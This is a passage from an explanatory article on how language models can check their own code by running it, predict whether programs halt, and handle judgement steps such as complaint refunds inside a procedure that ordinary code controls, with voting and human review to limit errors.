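Running the code makes some of these mistakes easier to find. In an example from *CWM*, Meta's model writes a solution to a contest problem, makes up several inputs, predicts the result for each and then runs the program to compare. A mismatch would show that the program doesn't do what the model predicted. However, a misreading of the problem may make the program and the prediction wrong in the same way, and the comparison would then miss the mistake.

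A model can also judge whether a program will ever stop. Running the program can't settle this, because a program still running after an hour might finish a second later or never. Meta's team tested this on 230 small Python programs, half of which never stop on some input. With reasoning, their model judged 94% correctly, and so did Qwen3-32B. These programs were much simpler than most real software, and no method can decide the question for every possible program.

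### Steps that need judgement

Some procedures contain steps that nobody can write as exact code. A company might have this rule for handling 500 complaints: read each one, offer a refund if the customer has a reasonable excuse for missing the deadline, and stop when refunds reach €10,000. Code can go through the complaints, add up the refunds and stop at the limit, but it's hard to write code that judges whether an excuse is reasonable.

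The practical solution is for code to run the procedure and call the model only for that decision. The software can give the model one complaint at a time, accept only "yes" or "no" as an answer and record the reason. Because the software tracks the position in the list and the total, the model can't lose either. MAKER also uses code to manage the loop and the state.

Voting helps less here than in the Tower of Hanoi. It can even out random variation between answers, but it won't correct a model that is consistently too strict about illness, for example. People may also disagree about the right answer. Meyerson and colleagues expect open-ended steps to involve uncertainty that voting can't remove. When answers are longer than a yes or no, the software also needs a way to detect when two wordings mean the same thing.

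How much damage a wrong judgement does depends on how the procedure is arranged. If the model judges 98% of the complaints correctly and each decision is independent, about ten of the 500 customers get the wrong answer and the other 490 are unaffected. But the €10,000 limit makes later refunds depend on earlier ones, so a mistaken refund can use up money that a later customer should have received. The company could avoid this by having the model judge all the complaints first, letting a person review the doubtful ones and applying the limit only at the end.
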